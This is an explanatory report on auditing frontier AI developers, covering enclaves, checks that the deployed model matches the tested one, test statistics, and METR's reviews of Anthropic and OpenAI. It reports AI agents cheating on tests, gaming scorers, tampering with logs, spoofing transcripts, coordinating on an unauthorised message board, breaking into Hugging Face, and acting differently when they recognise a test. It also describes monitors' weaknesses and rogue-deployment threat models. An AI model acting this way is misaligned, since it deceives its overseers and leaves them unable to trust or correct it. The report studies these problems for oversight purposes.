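The simplest way to protect secrets is to keep them on the developer's premises. The developer screens the evaluators, has them sign confidentiality agreements and gives them company computers. Their accounts expire automatically and give access only to the systems they need, and the developer logs every file they read. Sensitive documents can stay in a supervised reading room.

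Thieves target evaluators too, which is a good reason to work this way. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case. The risk would be greater if an organisation of METR's size kept copies of several companies' unreleased models.

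On-site auditors can inspect original records instead of copies prepared for them, and the access log can show who opened a file, but neither proves that the company put every relevant record on the system. The company can also see from the log which files interest the auditor, so a dishonest manager would know which records to alter or delete first. An auditor can make this harder by copying a broad set of records to a protected folder at the start, before anyone knows which ones it will examine.

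Evaluators who work on site can still carry ideas to their next client. A clean team reduces that risk by separating the people who see a company's secrets from their colleagues. The evaluating organization names the team's members and gives them separate storage, and only approved conclusions leave the group. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods.

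A company can check that a clean team's files are separate, but it can't check what members say in private or remember in a later job. Separation also makes the audit's mistakes harder to catch, because the six METR employees can't show a puzzling result to the rest of METR.

### Secure enclaves

Some technical methods let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights. In the simplest version, the evaluator sends tests to the developer's server, which runs them and returns measurements. But the evaluator has to trust that the server used the right model, and the developer can read the test questions and train a later model on them.

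A secure enclave deals with both problems. It is a protected part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test, and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of what it has loaded.
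3. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the agreed program. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed results, such as the share of questions the model answered correctly.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the open-source privacy software PySyft, tried this approach in a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Charnock and colleagues note one drawback, which was that everyone had to be online at the same time. Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot with a small Gemini model had a similar aim.

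An enclave can provide good evidence that a particular program ran on particular weights and produced a particular score, provided the chip's maker is honest and the chip has no exploitable flaw. It doesn't show that customers receive the same model, so the auditor also has to compare the fingerprint of the tested weights with the fingerprint of those on the company's public servers.

Enclaves work well for tests that both sides can define in advance. They are much less useful for an investigation, because an auditor who finds something odd can't look further until both sides agree on a new program.

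### Cryptographic proofs about a model

With an enclave, the auditor has to trust the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, can remove most of the need for that trust. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the weights, and if the developer later substitutes different weights, the code won't match.

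Suppose the weights are *w*, the published code is *c*, the test questions are *x* and the answers are *y*. The developer produces a proof that it knows some *w* for which two statements hold:

- commitment(*w*) = *c*
- model(*w*, *x*) = *y*

The auditor checks the proof without seeing *w*. If the proof is valid, the committed model gave those answers, so the developer can't have used a safer model for the test. Researchers have also designed proofs about training data. A developer could use one to show, for example, that a certain text was not in the data it had committed to.

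The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such tools would probably have to become more efficient at large computations before companies could use them reliably at scale. For now, an auditor of a frontier model can more realistically ask for the commitment alone, which takes almost no computing and lets the auditor check later whether the developer has changed the weights.

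If full proofs became affordable, they would save a regulator a lot of work, since checking one is quick and needs no knowledge of the model. But they can only establish claims that can be expressed as calculations, such as "The model answered fewer than 20% of these questions correctly." They couldn't establish that the safety team was free to delay the release. A proof about a company's public model also can't rule out a more dangerous one kept for internal use, so an auditor would still need the company's computing records.

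## Testing the system and checking the company's records

Once access is agreed, the auditor can start fieldwork, which means testing the system and then comparing the company's records with its promises. Running the tests first makes sense because the auditor can use any strange results to decide which records to ask for.

### Confirming which model is under test

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a system can change while keeping its name, so the name alone doesn't identify the configuration a safety claim is about. The auditor therefore records the exact configuration before testing it and checks that customers receive the same one.

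An auditor with inside access can check that the deployed model is the one that was tested by comparing the digital fingerprints of their weights. The auditor should choose which public servers to check, and when, without warning the company. A regulator could easily repeat this check, since comparing two fingerprints takes no knowledge of AI. Secure enclaves could eventually extend the check to every user. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a design that gives users signed proof that an answer came from the audited model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that reliable proof that the tested and deployed models match was one to four years away, partly because existing AI chips may not be secure enough.

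An auditor without inside access has to work from the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for measuring how unlikely each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Harmless differences in settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unlikely under any settings. In trials on 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 7%. When a different model wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Given these error rates, an alarm justifies asking for the server records but not accusing anyone of fraud.

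A dishonest company might also recognise the auditor's questions and send them to the genuine model while giving everyone else a cheaper one, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns. Outside tests should therefore look like ordinary traffic. The company could instead mix answers from the two models at random to make the substitution harder to detect, a tactic that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers.

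If the fingerprints don't match, there may be an innocent explanation, such as the company serving a compressed copy of the model at busy times. The auditor would then have to test that copy too or exclude it from the conclusion. It is worse if the company can't say which version it was serving on a given date, because then nobody can connect the test results with what customers received.

### Repeating the developer's own tests

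If a developer reports that its model finds 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, an auditor can check the claim by repeating a random sample of 200 tests. The standard error for that sample is √(0.896 × 0.104 / 200), or about 2.2 percentage points, so if the reported score is accurate, about 95% of such samples would score within roughly four points of it. A result of 87% would be consistent with the claim, while 75% would need an explanation.

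A model's test result may depend on the software around it, which OpenAI calls the harness in its guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The harness includes the prompts and tools the model receives, a way to keep track of a long task, and the rules for retrying after a mistake. A model that fails a task in a simple harness may finish it in a better one, so OpenAI wants evaluators to choose the harness according to the claim they are testing.

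| Claim | Suitable set-up | Risk of using another |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | The strongest harness and budget that a capable user could reasonably have | The model looks less capable than it is |
| Model A is better than model B | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with harnesses fixed in advance | The score reflects the tools instead of the models |
| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack from the kind of person the safeguards are supposed to stop | The safeguards look stronger than they are |

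A model's score can depend as much on its budget of tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) as on its tools. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested. OpenAI says evaluators should report such a score as the result for that harness and budget, since a larger budget might produce a higher one.

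An auditor who gets 75% should therefore repeat the test with the developer's harness and budget. If the scores then match, the developer's mistake was not publishing its set-up. If they still differ, the developer may have run the test several times and reported the best score, so the auditor should ask for the records of every run.

OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to use its own product, Codex, for at least one baseline. But most of its advice would make the tests harder on OpenAI, because stronger harnesses reveal more of a model's dangerous abilities and more weaknesses in its safeguards. The guidance does not settle how to test whether a model is inclined to misbehave, as opposed to whether it can.

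### Tests the developer has not seen

Repeating a developer's tests shows whether it reported the results honestly, but the developer still chose what to measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more freedom, including the power to set their own metrics and to change the audit's scope when they find something unexpected.

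Private tests also guard against contamination, which happens when a model has already seen the questions or can look up the answers. The auditor writes new tasks of similar difficulty and keeps them secret. A score of 90% on the public tasks and 60% on the private ones would suggest the model had memorised much of the public set. But the private tasks might be harder, so the auditor should also give both sets to people, or to an older model that can't have seen either.

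New tasks may contain mistakes. In one AISI cyber test, a wrong setting made the task impossible to solve, so a model that gave up would have scored zero whatever its ability. The model AISI was testing instead ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure, and set off a security alert. Having someone solve each task before the model attempts it would catch many such errors.

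High scores need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. AISI ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five broke the rules, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some searched the internet for solutions. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

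Cheating can change a result a great deal. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a human. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people read the transcripts and METR excluded the successes that came from cheating. An auditor should publish both figures, because the first overstates the model's ability on its own, but readers need it to judge the exclusions.

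### Bringing out the model's full ability

Underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it. The auditor therefore has to try hard to make the model succeed, using good tools, many attempts and advice from people who know the subject.

A low success rate can also be misleading. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. On average, an attacker would pay $2,500 for a success, which many criminals could afford. That average cost is more useful to a regulator than the 98% failure rate, as long as the attacker can retry without getting caught.

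Models may also do worse than they could. Some refuse the task, and the auditor should count these refusals separately from failures. Others might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to the model that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove the ability. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of the runs with this threat, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend), compared with none of the runs without it. OpenAI concludes that the good scores are reassuring, but less so because of these suspicions.

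### Attacking the safeguards

AISI's experts found one pattern of attack on GPT-5.5 that worked across all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them, and they built their own harness to apply it throughout long tasks. Testers who only typed in requests by hand might have reported that the safeguards were sound. Giving testers unlimited time, however, would exaggerate the danger from ordinary criminals. Testers should therefore report what kind of attacker they imitated and how much effort they put in.

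Realistic tests can harm people outside them. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability with internet access and with Anthropic's cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default. Auditors need sealed networks for these tests, though a model can more easily recognise a sealed network as artificial.

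### How much a clean run proves

If an auditor sends 3,000 dangerous requests and the filters block every one, the failure rate could still be above zero. Let *p* be the true chance of failure on each request. The chance that *n* independent requests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of 3,000 requests produces a failure, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would see no failures in 3,000 requests less than 5% of the time.

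A failure rate just under 0.1% would still let through almost 1,000 requests in a million. To support a claim of one failure in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 requests. If the auditor discards the failed run and starts again until the result is clean, the bound is no longer valid.

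The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the use covered by the claim, and that the auditor recognises every failure. AI tests seldom meet these conditions. If the 3,000 requests are really 100 requests, each reworded 30 times, and the rewordings tend to pass or fail together, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would raise the bound to about 3%. If the auditor recognises only 80% of failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support a bound of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

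The difference between tests and real use can matter far more, because attackers don't pick their requests at random. Once someone finds a disguise that works, the filters may fail nearly every time for anyone who knows it, however many ordinary requests they blocked in the test. The 0.1% figure describes the auditor's set of requests, and only the deliberate attacks show how well the safeguards resist a determined person.

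### When the model recognises the test

If models can recognise tests, even a perfectly random sample of tests can give biased results, and this problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than AISI expected. The post also finds that models often consider whether they are being tested, and that some behave differently when they believe someone is watching. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

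A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models at OpenAI handled warnings in tests and in similar real work. All six handled them worse in the tests, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

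Much of the gap seems to come from what the models thought was being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its task, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real work.

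Claude Fable 5.2 seems to respond differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the same sentence barely affected its predecessor. The work took a couple of days and covered a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. If both results hold, tests make some models look more careless than they are in real use and others more honest, so auditors can't apply one standard correction for models recognising that they are being tested.

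Developers don't always publish what an auditor would need to correct, case by case, for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Using tools that read a model's internals, Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The 43% may also be too low, since Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

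Auditors can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use. OpenAI has models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the software tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the situation is artificial. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Auditors therefore need to recheck last year's tests before reusing them.

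Measuring the problem directly also helps. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and separately analysed how well the models could tell a test from real deployment. Redwood Research argues that measurements like this should determine how far anyone trusts a clean result, because a test is reassuring only if it would have caught a badly behaved model. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access to models' internals, so that they can look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. Apollo would benefit from that access, but its argument is sound, because evaluators can't detect unstated recognition by reading transcripts.

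Tests can still help auditors compare models. In OpenAI's study, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. An auditor could fairly use such a test to say that one model ignores warnings less often than another, but not to say how often either will ignore them in real use.

### Comparing decision records with policy

Testing a system can't show whether the company acted on the results, so the auditor also reads the records of the company's decisions. Suppose the safety framework requires the safety team to approve every release after seeing the final test results. The auditor should start from the server logs of what the company released and look for an approval for each release, because a folder of approvals would omit any release that was never approved. A missing approval is a clear failure. An approval dated 3 June for a model whose tests finished on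 5 June is a subtler one, because the team approved the release before it could have seen the final results.

For large sets of records, the auditor can work from a sample. If 5% of the records are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). A check of this size is small enough for a regulator to repeat, provided the auditor has kept the full list of records and the method of drawing the sample.

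The calculation holds only if the auditor draws the sample at random from a complete list and recognises every false record in it. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%. Sampling also can't reveal missing records, such as an incident that nobody wrote down, and it is likely to miss rare problems. If one record in 1,000 is false, a sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including a false one. Because a single bad release could be catastrophic, the auditor should read the records of every major release decision and use sampling only for routine matters such as staff training.

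### Using AI to read the records

A frontier developer can produce more transcripts in a day than an audit team could read in a year, so auditors increasingly have AI models read them first. Suppose 100 of a million transcripts show serious misbehaviour, and the AI model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The auditor then has about 90 real cases and 1,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 180 hours, compared with more than 160,000 hours to read all million transcripts.

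The ten missed cases are harder to deal with because they are scattered among almost a million unflagged transcripts. A person who read a few hundred of those would almost certainly find none. For its study of cheating, AISI refined its AI reader several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples that people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. AISI still presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. An auditor can also estimate how many cases an AI reader misses by planting known cases among real transcripts, although planted cases may be easier to spot.

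More worryingly, the errors may not be random, because two models may share a blind spot, particularly if the same company trained both. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model a chance to sabotage the tests. An auditor should therefore prefer a different developer's model to read the records. But sending one company's secret records to a competitor's servers would be unacceptable, so the auditor may have to run a model with downloadable weights on the audited company's premises.

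AI readers can also confidently describe events that never happened, and METR has found AI assistants unreliable in an investigation. Every finding in the report should rest on an original record that a person has read.

### Interviewing staff and following up discrepancies

Interviews work best after the auditor has read the records, because the questions can then be specific. Employees asked how the company approves releases will tend to recite the policy, so it is more useful to ask the person who approved the last release which test results they had seen, and to ask the engineer who ran the tests, separately, when the last one finished. If the approver says the tests were complete but the engineer remembers half of them still running, the auditor can probably settle the question from the computer logs. If nobody can describe a time when the safety team delayed a release, the auditor should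 look for test results that would have justified a delay.

By this stage the auditor will have a list of discrepancies. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors before the report is final, without influencing its conclusions. The company may have a good explanation, such as that an approval with the wrong date came from an office in another time zone. The auditor should ask for evidence of the explanation and check whether it accounts for the other discrepancies. If a sample of 60 records contains a false one, the auditor should find out who wrote it and read everything else that person approved, because there may be more false records outside the sample.

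Developers also re-examine evaluators' findings. After AISI reported Mythos 5's behaviour in its cyber tests, Anthropic investigated the transcripts and published its analysis alongside an independent report from the institute, so readers could compare the two accounts. Publishing both accounts is better than privately negotiating a single version.

The last step is to check the repairs, and auditors often run out of time for it. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in the summer of 2026 examining how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Until someone repeats the original test on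 the repaired system, the audit report should describe the fix as the company's claim.

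## What audits of frontier developers have found

METR has done most of the published fieldwork inside frontier developers. Between August 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, assessed four companies at once, investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI, and measured how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. None of this was a full frontier audit as Brundage and colleagues define it, because each project covered only one kind of risk or one incident. But METR saw evidence unavailable to the public and published its conclusions.

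### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not quite negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successor's training data. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025, and ten weeks later its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

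METR read the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal review of it and samples of the company's test data. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that no training had weakened the abilities being tested. The answers were Anthropic's own claims, so METR wanted to compare them with the accounts of employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but METR interviewed only one person before it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview can't rule out much.

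Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and anyone monitoring its reasoning will then see nothing wrong. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, which is the kind that an audit based on trust can catch.

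An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, mostly because Anthropic had addressed the others. METR still thought Opus 4 might reason about bad goals "instinctively", without writing anything down. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had increased between models.

METR had only three weeks for the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February to 4 March 2026, and the model was already on sale. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model couldn't hide bad goals from the company's tests. Some of METR's confidence in its overall conclusion came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident, evidence that an auditor working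 before release wouldn't have had.

Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do an entry-level researcher's job was a staff survey. None of the 16 participants believed better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement within three months. METR compared this result with the model's system card, the technical document Anthropic publishes with each release, and found that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Three had said a replacement was likely, and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and recommended more rigorous ways to rule out dangerous abilities.

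Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment had methodological problems. The experiment measured whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and it had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming agent, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

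Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR thought publishing them would have hurt the company somewhat and given the public little information, although METR would have released part of one. METR also reworded a minor point in its own review to reveal less about the model's training. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, a power METR wants to remove from future agreements.

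METR was more critical of Anthropic's February risk report, saying that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May. For the update, Anthropic gave METR more evidence, including the questions from a staff survey and details of how the company followed up with participants.

METR disputed the wording of a claim in the public version of Anthropic's August risk report that AI had not yet made the company's research twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic did say it was less confident of this than before because its tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do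 exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic also wrote in the private version that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

METR calculated from one indicator in the private report that research was going 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold.

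Most of these reviews resemble AAL-1, because METR relied heavily on Anthropic's documents and answers. The review of the August report is closer to AAL-2, since METR wrote it during a longer study that gave it extensive internal data.

### Rogue deployments at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested internal models, read their chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It sorted its findings under means, motive and opportunity. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that one researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where he had to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to start a rogue deployment without getting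 caught.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's report, gives some of the figures:

- **Means:** The agents' time horizon was more than two days, although 16% of their successes on hard tasks involved cheating. On a test of subversion they scored about 72%, compared with about 90% for human experts.
- **Motive:** METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misaligned behaviour.
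- **Opportunity:** Monitors caught more than 80% of the bad behaviour in artificial scenarios.

A second summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), says METR saw no long-term power-seeking goals in real use or training at any of the four companies. In one incident, an agent cheated on a task and then widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look plausible to a human reviewer. METR also warned that detection methods might be overfitted, that monitoring had predictable gaps and that researchers have no standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour.

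The protection an 80% catch rate gives depends on what the company does after an alarm. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of escaping notice. The chance that at least one goes unnoticed is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but the chance that all ten do is only about one in ten million. A company that stops and investigates at the first alarm is therefore much safer than one that blocks the attempt and carries on. The catch rate may be lower outside artificial scenarios.

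METR also gave each company a private report. METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public report notes otherwise. The work went beyond AAL-1 because METR tested internal models and saw the companies' own evidence, but a month divided among four companies is too short for AAL-2.

### Six days at OpenAI

Seven weeks after METR published those findings, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises trying to establish independently what the agents had done, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI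 had defined as in scope.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 took part in the attack. At ten seconds each, the messages would take about 194 hours to read, while three people working six ten-hour days would have only 180 hours. The investigators also had transcripts to read, which is why they relied so heavily on AI assistants.

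The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt (2026) says the agents tried to tamper with logs. Auditors normally check an AI assistant's summary against the original record, but that doesn't help if the original is forged. They need a second set of records that the agents couldn't alter, such as logs kept by the company the agents attacked.

In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. The investigators concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating. The difference matters because a developer can protect answers by storing them elsewhere, but agents that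 study how to fool a scorer could undermine any test marked by software.

The conclusion about motive is still an interpretation. The investigators couldn't query the model, so they couldn't change the situation and see whether it behaved differently. They had to infer the agents' motives from what the agents wrote, some of which was false.

OpenAI had broad redaction rights, but METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. Because the investigators worked on site with original records, their evidence was closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1. However, the investigation lasted six days, less than the few weeks that even AAL-1 requires, and covered only one incident.

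### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took much longer. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a person-year, roughly a twentieth of the effort assumed for each thorough audit in the earlier staffing calculation. This work was separate from the embedded evaluation that began in October.

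METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything would stop it from speeding up further. Its evidence included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and about 15 interviews, according to a METR list quoted by Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information. METR also worked closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data and commented on the analysis.

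METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Growth in Anthropic's scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
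| The same estimate under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier published figure, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| Staff members' guesses about their own productivity | Up to 12 |

METR dismissed the last figure as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. But the guesses could be consistent with a doubling. If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time. That makes it only about 1.85 times as fast.

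The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to explain. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to tests than those of other developers. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Because the estimate is a ratio, that would make later progress look like a bigger acceleration. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work could be slower, but METR says the index has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world impact.

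Even if the pace of progress has doubled, AI may be responsible for only part of the increase. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If that is right and progress has exactly doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

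This engagement came closer to AAL-2 than METR's others. It lasted almost three months, and METR based its conclusions on internal data as well as interviews. But it covered only one question, and Anthropic's staff supplied the data and helped analyse it.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that redactions had happened, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the report still doesn't let the public judge the evidence for itself, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal.

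Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

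McCandlish's argument for the redactions is stronger than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy, because publishing methods that speed up AI development could do harm if faster development is dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. McCandlish also isn't neutral. He is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and METR's findings bear on whether the company has crossed a threshold in its responsible scaling policy.

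The danger of giving competitors a roadmap is a reason not to publish the full report, but not a reason to withhold it from a regulator or a second evaluator who would read it in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full report. They would learn most from the analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted. That analysis bears directly on whether progress will speed up further, a question METR itself had trouble deciding.

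### What outsiders learned

The table compares the four engagements by what they added to the developers' public accounts.

| Engagement | New information | Effect on a developer's claim | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|---|
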